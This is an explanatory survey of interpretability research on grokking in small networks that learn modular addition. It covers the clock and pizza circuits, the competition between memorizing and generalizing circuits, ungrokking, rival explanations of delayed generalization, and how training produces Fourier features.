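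The pizza network still depends on averaging, and would fail if an experimenter removed the averaging without replacing it. That ablation compares a working network with a broken one, whereas changing the attention rate compares two networks that work differently. An explanation of how this particular network adds has to include averaging, as does an explanation of why a pizza network with only one circle left fails when its two inputs are a certain distance apart. Averaging is unnecessary only for explaining why the network does well on unseen pairs, since a clock network does equally well on them.

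In both networks, the score on each circle is a positive number times $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. That number is constant in the clock. In the pizza it depends on $a-b$, but it is never zero because 59 is odd, so no two numbers sit exactly opposite each other on the circle. The argument that explained the clock's accuracy depends only on these numbers being positive, so it also works for the pizza, as long as the real network stays close enough to its formula.

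Proofs about idealized networks suggest that even more of the detail is unnecessary. In the networks that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers, each neuron adds a cosine wave in a to a cosine wave in b, and its output weights also follow a cosine wave. If the shift of the output wave equals the sum of the two input shifts, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy in the limit of infinite width, so the smooth shape of the cosine may not matter either.

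But a description can also leave out too much. Every network that generalizes perfectly here computes a + b modulo p, as would a lookup table containing all the answers, so describing the networks this way only restates that they succeed. A good shared description has to cover both the clock and the pizza and still explain how a network's parts produce the right answer.

### A shared algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose such a description, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, when 9 and 8 are added on a twelve-hour clock, the sum leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore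 5, the only number on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

This works because 12 is 3 × 4. A prime such as 113 can't be factored this way, but a Fourier feature does something similar. For instance, a wave of frequency 14 barely separates the right answer from the numbers 8 above and 8 below it. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of near-equivalent numbers an approximate coset. A wave of frequency 35 separates these numbers but barely separates some others. Each frequency narrows down the candidates, and the right answer is the one with the highest total score across frequencies.

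The basic component is a "simple neuron", which adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Its output wave is shifted by the sum of the two input shifts, the same condition as in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron in the first layer is active only on an approximate coset containing the right answer, and that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies for modulus 113, or six for a modulus ten times larger, are enough to give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores lower than the right one by more than a tenth of the top score.

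To test the proposal, they trained transformers with attention rates of 0 and 1, and networks without attention, using one to four layers and a wide range of training settings. The most direct evidence is that replacing the neurons' activity with fitted waves left accuracy intact in most settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus. With modulus 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that divide 66 and so produce exact cosets.

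Not all networks that generalize use a logarithmic number of frequencies, though. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding generalize while using every available frequency, about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. These results are still consistent with the idea that each frequency narrows down the answer and that enough of them together leave only one candidate.

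The description may not hold outside small networks trained on this one task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes sums over weekdays, months and hours. Unlike the clock and pizza circuits, the model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum using Fourier features, then converts it to the right period, such as 7 or 12.

### One network, two descriptions

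An overlapping team later questioned whether the clock exists in trained networks at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency, and the points formed a disc, as midpoints do. The neurons in both networks were also most active when a was close to b, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the pizza. Across hundreds of other networks, the two architectures had very similar statistics.

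Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both architectures use the same algorithm and that the clock does not occur naturally. Their evidence supports a large overlap between the architectures better than it supports these conclusions. Their appendix shows that the two architectures differ strongly in gradient symmetricity, although neither of the older measures separates them in every case. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a wave in a + b from the attention stage. A pure pizza account would also have to explain why the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b when Zhong and colleagues cut down its embeddings.

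Later papers don't agree on terminology. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as a clock, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) counts two algorithms but also reports the proposal to unify them. Part of the disagreement is over what "the same circuit" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways circuits in different models can correspond, including what they do, when they form in training and how they are arranged geometrically. The clock and the pizza clearly match in what they do, but researchers disagree about whether they also match in geometry.

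The argument about generalization doesn't depend on whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm, because networks can still add with different internal geometry. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied networks that keep the embeddings of a and b separate instead of adding them. In those networks, the neurons' inputs fill four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a ring.

The dispute does raise a new difficulty, because two teams described the circuit of the same trained network differently. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one circuit explanation of a network meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit.

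They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested each placement by overwriting those neurons with their values from another input, as in the earlier example with 64 and 71. Even by this stricter test, 159 placements were perfect, including some for each formula.

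When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of a formula, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR probably makes the problem look worse than it is for modular addition. Apart from a little added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so many labels can fit a neuron. A description of the addition network has to fit 12,769 input pairs. Consistent with this, networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. But richer data don't guarantee a unique circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

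Another difference is that Nanda and colleagues also deleted the ten key patterns, which ruined the network's performance. Keeping a circuit and deleting the rest shows only that the circuit is sufficient. Their deletion shows that the network had no other working method that avoided those patterns. It doesn't show how the network produces the patterns, and the clock and pizza algorithms differ in how they do so. So this evidence is strongest for the part of the circuit that the two algorithms share, which is the part needed to explain generalization.

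Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that having many explanations does no harm if each one lets people predict and control the network. This is often reasonable for the mechanism question. Someone who wants to know whether the XOR network will answer correctly can use any of the 85 circuits, at least for inputs like those in the test. The reply is less satisfactory for the training question. Suppose the explanation is that weight decay favours one circuit because it gets the same logits from smaller weights. To test this, researchers need to know which weights belong to the circuit, and two circuits that are equally good for prediction and control can have weights of very different sizes.

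## Competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed explanation of this kind. It proposes that a network learning modular addition contains two circuits, one that has memorized the training answers and one that adds. Weight decay gradually shifts the network from memorizing to adding, because the adding circuit produces the same logits with smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues had suspected something similar after seeing the weights shrink. Varma and colleagues derived further predictions from this idea and tested them by training networks under new conditions.

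### Efficiency and the three conditions for grokking

Training with weight decay minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the training pairs, which falls as the network gives the right answers a higher probability. In the second term, θ is all the parameters, ‖θ‖ is their norm, and α is the strength of weight decay.

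Once the network gets every training pair right, the cross-entropy and the weight penalty push the weights in opposite directions. Doubling all the logits changes none of the answers but makes the network more confident, so the cross-entropy falls. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where increasing the logits further would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the cross-entropy.

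Suppose two circuits both get the training pairs right, but one is more efficient, meaning it needs a smaller parameter norm to produce equally large logits. Strengthening the efficient circuit while weakening the other keeps the training logits the same and lowers the penalty on parameter norm, so the total loss can keep falling long after training accuracy is perfect. This shift changes the network's answers to unseen pairs, where the circuits disagree.

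Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together produce grokking. The network must be able to fit its training set with either a circuit that generalizes or one that doesn't. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient. It must also be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would generalize from the start.

To check that these conditions are enough, they built a simulation containing almost nothing else. Two fixed lookup tables replace the circuits. For a training pair, both tables give a logit of 1 to the right answer. For a test pair, the generalizing table still does, but the memorizing table gives a logit of 1 to a wrong answer. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table, so the simulated network answers test pairs correctly when the generalizing table is stronger.

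A table at strength w has norm $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ sets how quickly outputs grow as weights are scaled up. Each strength is the product of two trainable numbers, and starting one of them close to zero makes its table slow to learn.

The simulation groks when P is 1 for the generalizing table and 2 for the memorizing table, and the generalizing table starts slowly. The memorizing table dominates early. The generalizing table grows noticeably only from around step 2,500, and the test loss then drops. When Varma and colleagues raised the generalizing table's norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When they let both tables learn equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss. They didn't run a version without a generalizing table, though its result would be easy to predict.

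They also prove how the competition ends. If the circuits give identical logits on the training set and κ is below 2, the loss is lowest when the strengths satisfy

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation uses κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a table with half the norm ends up eight times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit produces all of the logits. Neither result depends on α, so stronger weight decay does not change each circuit's share of the logits, although it makes them smaller overall.

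### Why memorization gets more expensive

The simulation assumes that the generalizing table is more efficient. For real networks, Varma and colleagues derive this from the size of the training set. When a pair is added and the network is trained again, a solution that already gets the pair right can stay the same, but one that gets it wrong has to fit an extra answer, which takes a larger weight norm. A circuit that adds gets every new pair right, so it needs the same norm for 2,000 pairs as for 10,000, while a memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new pair, so its norm keeps rising.

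For a handful of pairs, memorizing should be cheaper than adding. As the training set grows, the cost of memorizing rises while the cost of adding stays flat, so at some point they cross. Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size. Above it, weight decay favours the adding circuit, and below it the memorizing circuit. (On a task with few possible inputs, even the complete table might be too small to reach it.)

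Because α cancels out of the comparison, the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is nonzero. This prediction is risky because one might well expect a stronger penalty to let a network generalize from fewer examples.

The argument starts from a circuit that generalizes and is about the resources that circuit needs. It does not prove that a simple function will generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues say nobody has established that link between simplicity and generalization for individual functions.

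### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113, the same task Nanda and colleagues used. Their first prediction was that memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while addition does not. To measure each circuit separately, they trained networks that had only one of them. For memorization, they trained on random labels, which can only be memorized. For addition, they trained on large datasets and kept networks in which more than 95 percent of the size of the logits came from cosines in a + b − c.

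They then varied the weight decay, the random seed and the size of the training set, and compared networks whose correct answers had similar logits. The parameter norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of training pairs among memorizers but stayed flat among adders. Efficiency varied quite a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorizers were more efficient than some of the adders. So the theory describes a tendency, and the critical size varies from run to run.

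The next two predictions concern what Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks added perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset is below the critical size, memorizing it is more efficient than adding, so the network should lose its ability to add. In runs on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, training accuracy stayed at 100 percent, while accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero for the smallest subsets, as predicted.

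The second prediction was that test accuracy would fall sharply from near-perfect to near-zero as the subset shrank, and the third was that weight decay would not change the subset size at which this happened. Both predictions held, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and the composition of permutations. Networks ungrokked on these tasks too, and for most of them the transition again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

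Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In ungrokking, however, the network is trained further only on a subset of its original training pairs, all of which it already answered correctly.

The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, in which a network trained from scratch near the critical dataset size ends up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly semi-grokked, one with a test accuracy of 83 percent. Others had middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In a run on 1,532 pairs, test accuracy stayed at about 55 percent for ten million epochs and then rose to 100 percent.

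Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory didn't strictly require semi-grokking, because training might instead have kept one circuit and dropped the other. Their theorem arguably even suggests that semi-grokking shouldn't occur. In a simple network without bias terms, κ equals the number of layers, so with two or more layers, training should keep only the more efficient circuit.

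The two sets of experiments also give different critical sizes. Networks that had ungrokked reached about 70 percent test accuracy on subsets of 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a semi-grokking run needed around 2,000 pairs for the same accuracy. If only the efficiencies mattered, the starting weights would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, since the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. They also found that on small subsets, networks that had already learned addition reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. Training from random weights had therefore not found the lowest-loss solution, which is the only one the theorem describes.

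### Two solutions in one network

The theory requires that a network can hold both circuits at once, as more or less separate parts. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, tested this by making part of the training set impossible to learn by rule. They trained a network with one layer of 500 neurons to add numbers modulo 97, using half of all pairs and replacing 35 percent of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network got close to 100 percent on both the corrupted pairs and the test set, although a network that only adds would get most of the corrupted pairs wrong and one that only memorizes would fail on the test set.

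To find out what each neuron did, they scored it by how periodic its weights are. They split the weights into frequency components, then divided the sum of the components' fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if only one frequency is present, and 1/p if all p frequencies contribute equally. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

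Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell, while accuracy on the test set and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the corrupted answers. This is good evidence that the network memorizes and generalizes with two separable parts, since damage to a single circuit doing both would have impaired both.

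Weight decay reduced the group of memorizing neurons. With strong weight decay, training accuracy settled near 65 percent, the share of training labels that were correct, and test accuracy was 100 percent. For the corrupted pairs, the network gave the true sums instead of the trained answers. In such runs, the network first fitted all the training data and generalized, and only later dropped the corrupted answers. This result goes beyond the theory of Varma and colleagues, in which both circuits fit the training set equally well. Here the network lost some training accuracy because memorizing the corrupted answers required too much weight.

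Doshi and colleagues found that increasing weight decay let networks generalize from smaller training sets, which seems to conflict with the third prediction. But their networks started from random weights and trained for only 2,000 steps, so stronger weight decay may only have made them generalize sooner. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a network with about 12,000 parameters that learned addition modulo 10. Two runs in ten grokked without weight decay, nine in ten with a weight decay of 0.1, and none with 1.0. The ungrokking experiments trained networks to convergence, so they are a better test of where training ends up. Still, the predicted independence can't hold at every strength of weight decay. At the highest setting Doshi and colleagues tried, the weights kept shrinking until the network failed on both training and test pairs.

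Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found two competing groups of neurons on a different task, called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 values, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, but the network isn't told which three. Merrill and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples. They then deleted neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, to find how few could reproduce the network's predictions. After grokking, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. Before grokking, the number needed was orders of magnitude larger.

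These few neurons had about the same average norm as the rest until shortly before test accuracy jumped, when their norm began to grow rapidly. The other neurons' norms decayed. Merrill and colleagues think the growth probably caused the takeover, but they only observed the growth and did not intervene on it.

They also found that the early, dense network is "not exactly memorizing". In a transformer learning modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs was already above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, as would happen if training on 64 + 71 also taught the network 71 + 64. Networks learning division, where the order matters, did not show this early above-chance accuracy. So a "memorizing" circuit can generalize a little, and the boundary between memorizing and generalizing circuits is less clean than in the theory of Varma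 and colleagues, who say that their explanation relies on there being no circuits in between.

### What the word "circuit" contributes

All of this is evidence about the training question, and ungrokking is the clearest evidence. A network that can already add is trained further under the same rule, on either a larger or a smaller part of the same table. It continues to add only with the larger part. By Woodward's criterion, the number of training pairs therefore makes a difference to which solution training keeps.

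It is less certain that training set size makes this difference through efficiency. Varma and colleagues set a circuit's efficiency directly only in the simulation. In real networks, they changed the size of the training set. Shrinking it makes memorizing more efficient, but also makes it faster and leaves fewer examples of the rule. The measurements on pure memorizers and pure adders show that efficiency changes in the predicted direction. An experiment that changed a circuit's efficiency without changing the data would be more convincing.

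The theory also needs very little of what Nanda and colleagues discovered. None of the four predictions involves a frequency or a cosine. One could replace "the Fourier circuit" with "a solution whose efficiency does not fall as the training set grows" and derive the same predictions. The lookup tables in the simulation have no inner workings. Varma and colleagues used the Fourier algorithm to pick out pure adders when they measured efficiency, but even there they checked only the logits. They say they don't understand the memorization algorithm. To measure memorization in a mixed network, they subtracted the cosine part from the logits and used the remainder, which they warn makes memorization look weaker than it is.

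"Circuit" may be only a name for a way of behaving, since models with no circuits to discover can also generalize late. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) derives grokking mathematically for linear models, which its subtitle describes as grokking "without understanding". In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), a linear model grokked when its loss included a penalty on the weights, but had not grokked after a million epochs without the penalty. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore not evidence that two circuits are competing, even when it depends on weight decay.

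But the theory does make one claim about the inside of the network, that the two solutions are separate parts and that training can strengthen one while weakening the other. Behaviour alone can't establish this, because a test accuracy of 83 percent could come from a mixture of two circuits or from one circuit that works for most pairs. The ablations by Doshi and colleagues are the right kind of evidence to decide between these, but they were done on networks trained on corrupted labels, not on semi-grokked ones. In this theory, a circuit is a separable part that requires weights of a certain size. Knowing the part's algorithm helped Doshi and colleagues find it, but Merrill and colleagues found theirs by looking only at the sizes of the weights.

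Shifting weight between two fixed circuits doesn't fully explain even the fall in parameter norm. In one of the runs that Varma and colleagues examined closely, both circuits' logits rose for over a thousand steps while the total norm fell, so training must also have been making the circuits more efficient, perhaps by removing weights that did nothing.

Efficiency also doesn't determine which of several circuits training will produce. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31 and changed only how the learning rule divides its corrections among the neurons. In the standard setup, the circuit used the equivalent of 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons. When every neuron received a correction of the same size, the circuit used 254. Both networks ran the same Fourier algorithm, with training loss and parameter norm within a few percent of each other,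 and reached test accuracies of 99.8 and 97.6 percent respectively. The two circuits were about equally efficient by the theory's measure, so something else must have determined which one formed. The result also shows that grokking doesn't require a small group of neurons to take over, as happened in the parity networks.

The theory therefore explains why training ends with a solution that generalizes, provided that one is available and the training set is large enough. It would apply equally to a network that added by carrying digits, as long as that circuit was efficient.

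Varma and colleagues are cautious about extending the theory to language models. A language model needs many circuits, for things such as spelling, grammar and facts, and no single one can fit the training data by itself, so it is hard to say how efficient any one of them is. Singh and co-workers had found that a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt fades during long training without weight decay but stays strong with it. Varma and colleagues suspect that this ability comes from a generalizing circuit that weight decay protects, though they did not test the idea.

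### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection is that networks can grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 90 percent of the pairs modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights. The network grokked even though its parameter norm rose throughout training. They conclude that weight decay and shrinking weights cannot explain grokking in general.

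In their account, the important change is in the network's features, the quantities it computes internally. Early in training the network is "lazy", meaning it fits the data while its features barely move from their random starting values. In this regime it behaves like a linear model and generalizes badly on tasks those features don't suit. Later it enters the "rich" regime, where the features adapt to the task and test performance improves.

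Kumar and colleagues directly controlled how lazy training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant made training lazier and lengthened the delay before generalization, while a small one removed it. This worked on handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. On this view, earlier researchers linked grokking to large starting weights because such weights also make a network lazy.

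*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains the apparent need for weight decay very differently. Once a network has fitted its training pairs, the easiest way to reduce the cross-entropy is to scale up all the logits. In the usual 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1 because of rounding. So if the logit of the right answer is about 16 higher than every other logit, the computer rounds that answer's probability to 1 and the loss to 0. The training signal for the right answer then disappears, and learning can stop before the network has generalized.

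They tested this by changing the numerical precision. With 64-bit numbers, the collapse came later and test accuracy rose higher, while with 16-bit numbers the collapse came sooner. They then replaced the exponential function that turns logits into probabilities with StableMax, a function that grows much more slowly. A network with two hidden layers, trained without weight decay on 40 percent of the pairs modulo 113, had stayed at chance with the standard function. With StableMax it grokked, while its weights grew substantially.

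In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that points along the current weights, which mostly just scales up the logits. Networks then generalized with almost no delay. Prieto and colleagues infer that weight decay helps in these tasks mainly by keeping the logits from growing out of control. This suggests another explanation for why the Fourier circuit never formed when Nanda and colleagues switched off weight decay. Switching it off removes the pressure towards efficient circuits, but it may also let the floating-point arithmetic fail, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

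Varma and colleagues knew that others had seen grokking without weight decay, and they call this the biggest limitation of their theory. They argue that the theory is incomplete rather than wrong. Gradient descent may have its own bias towards efficient solutions, which would add to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why reducing weight decay usually slows grokking instead of preventing it.

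The reply is speculative but has some mathematical support. Prieto and colleagues cite proofs that, for a broad class of networks trained with cross-entropy, gradient descent without weight decay keeps increasing the margin of the right answer relative to the parameter norm. This ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and it can rise while the norm does. So growing weights don't by themselves refute the efficiency account. Prieto and colleagues add that the rounding errors cut this process short. If so, StableMax might work by letting it continue.

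The same defence doesn't cover Kumar and colleagues' example, because they trained their network with squared error. Squared error gives the logits fixed targets, so a network gains nothing by growing them indefinitely. Doshi and colleagues also used squared error, and their network also learned to add without weight decay. Weight decay removed the memorizing circuit in that network but wasn't needed to form the generalizing one.

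Much of the disagreement is about which of the three conditions each theory explains. Varma and colleagues explain why the generalizing circuit eventually wins, but list its slow development as an open problem. The lazy regime may explain the delay, because a network that first fits the data with random features takes time to form useful ones. Kumar and colleagues, in turn, accept that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas mathematically: a network first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards solutions with a smaller norm. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reviews the evidence and still describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

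Ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to add loses that ability after an experimenter removes most of its training pairs, is harder for the rival theories to explain. Such a network has already left the lazy regime, and with weight decay on, its logits do not grow without limit, so neither theory, as it stands, accounts for the loss. Varma and colleagues predicted it before they observed it, reasoning that memorizing a smaller set requires a smaller parameter norm.

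## Why training produces Fourier features

The efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues applies to any efficient way of adding, so it doesn't explain why networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* separates two questions. The reverse question is which circuit a trained network implements and which of its parts support generalization. The forward question is why gradient-based training produces that circuit from the addition table.

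The forward question is a narrower version of the training question. Someone could explain why sines and cosines appear without mentioning unseen pairs.

### One frequency per neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* examines a network that adds modulo 23 with a single layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one per number, and adds the weights for the two numbers it receives. It replaces a negative sum with zero and passes the result to the 23 logits through 23 output weights. In most of the experiments, the network trains on all 529 possible pairs because this makes training more stable and the weights easier to interpret.

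The Fourier circuit forms even when the training set contains every possible pair of inputs. Its formation therefore can't depend on having unseen pairs to generalize to, so explaining how the circuit forms does not yet explain why the network generalizes.

After training from random weights, each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave of one frequency, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency. If the input wave has a phase (a sideways shift) of φ, the output wave has a phase of 2φ, because both input numbers pass through the same input weights and each contributes φ. All 11 possible frequencies occur across the neurons. Among neurons that share a frequency, the phases are evenly spaced around the circle and the waves are about the same height.

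The even spread of phases matters because a single neuron is unreliable. If a neuron squared its input, its contribution to the logit for answer c would be proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(w_k c+2\varphi) + \cos(w_k(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

The first term in the square brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on φ and can favour wrong answers. When many neurons with evenly spread phases are added together, these two terms cancel, while the first adds up because it doesn't depend on φ. The paper compares this to a majority vote.

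If the spread is perfect and every frequency has the same number of neurons, then, apart from a constant and an overall scale, the logit is p/2 for the right answer, p/4 for each of the numbers 2a and 2b, and 0 for everything else. For 5 + 8 modulo 23, the answer 13 gets 11.5, while 10 and 16 get 5.75 each. The false peaks at 2a and 2b never disappear, but larger weights widen the gap between them and the right answer until the network gives them almost no probability.

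These formulas assume that neurons square their inputs, while those in the trained network set negative inputs to zero. The difference seems unimportant, because accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the experimenters replaced the neurons' function in the finished network with squaring, the absolute value or the fourth power. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. The circuit evidently relies on the part of the function that treats a number and its negative alike.

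### Competition from the random start

A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies, and training leaves only one. While the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the other frequencies and neurons. Its growth depends on its initial strength and on how far its output phase started from twice its input phase. Frequencies grow faster when these phases are better aligned, and stronger frequencies align faster, so a small initial advantage becomes a large one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the winning frequency depends on the starting weights. If all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the best-aligned initial phases wins with high probability.

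That last result has a proof, but the main theorems make the stronger assumption that each neuron starts with only one frequency. They also assume neurons with a squaring activation function, which in practice trained less stably than standard neurons.

The paper's account of grokking comes from a separate experiment that used 75 percent of the pairs for training and strong weight decay. In the first stage, about 2,200 steps long, the network fits its training pairs. Because it treats both numbers alike, it also gets a test pair right whenever the mirror image (the same numbers in reverse order) is in the training set. Merrill and colleagues saw much the same in a transformer. Test accuracy reaches about 70 percent, while the network fails on all the other test pairs. The network first learns the training pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, and its accuracy on the other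 training pairs drops to zero before it learns them too.

By the end of the first stage, one frequency stands out in each neuron, with noise at the others. In the second stage, the weights keep growing as the training loss falls, but weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is almost zero, and weight decay slowly removes the remaining noise.

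Doshi and colleagues found separate neurons for memorizing and adding, but here the memorized answers seem to depend on weak extra frequencies in the same neurons that carry the strong one. Deleting those frequencies at the end of the first stage would be a good test. The theorems about competition assume the complete table, so they can't confirm the three stages, which remain an interpretation of the training curves.

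### Getting the Fourier vectors from the addition table

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* starts by writing the weights as sums of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that this assumes the Fourier basis, and derives the waves from the training data instead. It studies a network with 2,000 neurons that adds two numbers modulo 113, with separate input weights for each number.

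The derivation can follow a single neuron with weight $u_a$ for a as the first number, weight $v_b$ for b as the second, and output weight $q_c$ for answer c. The neuron computes $h = u_a + v_b$, applies a smooth function σ, and adds $q_c\,\sigma(h)$ to the logit for c. When h is near zero, σ(h) is approximately $c_1 h + \tfrac{1}{2}c_2 h^2$ for constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

If all the weights start out small, the network at first gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Each training pair (x, y) then pushes $u_x$ by an amount proportional to

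$$\big(c_1 + c_2(u_x + v_y)\big)\,(q_{x+y} - \bar q)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average output weight and x + y is taken modulo p. In the complete table, x occurs once with every y, so x + y also takes every value once. The second factor therefore averages to zero, and so does any constant times it. The terms with $c_1$ and $c_2 u_x$ drop out, and the average push is

$$c_2\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_y v_y\, q_{x+y} - \bar v\,\bar q\Big)$$

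The sum is the dot product of the list v with the list q shifted by x places, or $v^{\top} S_x q$, where $S_x$ is the matrix that shifts a list by x places. With p = 3, for example, $S_1$ turns $(q_0, q_1, q_2)$ into $(q_1, q_2, q_0)$. These matrices are statistics of the training data, since the 1s in $S_x$ mark the answer for each second number when the first number is x.

Shifting by x places and then by y is the same as shifting by x + y, in either order. The shift matrices therefore commute, and they share a full set of eigenvectors, which are vectors that a matrix only multiplies by a number. To find them, suppose that shifting a list by one place multiplies every entry by ω. Starting from 1, the entries must be 1, ω, ω² and so on. After p places the list is back at its start, so $\omega^p = 1$, which means that $\omega = e^{2\pi i k/p}$ for some whole number k. Entry y of the eigenvector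 is

$$e^{2\pi i k y/p} = \cos\frac{2\pi k y}{p} + i\sin\frac{2\pi k y}{p}$$

These are the Fourier vectors, and the derivation used only the fact that adding x shifts the answers by x places.

Any list of p weights is a combination of Fourier vectors. Let $\hat u_k$, $\hat v_k$ and $\hat q_k$ be the amounts of frequency k in the neuron's three lists. Under weight decay of strength λ, training changes them approximately as follows, for every k except 0:

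$$\frac{d\hat u_k}{dt} = C\,\hat q_k\overline{\hat v_k} - \lambda \hat u_k,\qquad \frac{d\hat v_k}{dt} = C\,\hat q_k\overline{\hat u_k} - \lambda \hat v_k,\qquad \frac{d\hat q_k}{dt} = C\,\hat u_k\hat v_k - \lambda \hat q_k$$

C is a constant and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The only frequency in these equations is k, so the amount of frequency 14 in one list changes only in response to the amounts of frequency 14 in the other two.

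The frequencies compete because the growth terms in the equations are products. Suppose the phases are aligned and all three amounts have the same size A. Then $dA/dt = CA^2 - \lambda A$. Without weight decay, a frequency that starts at size A₀ would become infinite at time 1/(CA₀). One that starts at 0.02 would do so at time 50/C, when one that started at 0.01 would only have doubled. In a real network, the approximation fails once the weights are no longer small and the growth stops, but by then one frequency dominates. The equations also drive the phase of q towards the sum of the phases of u and v.

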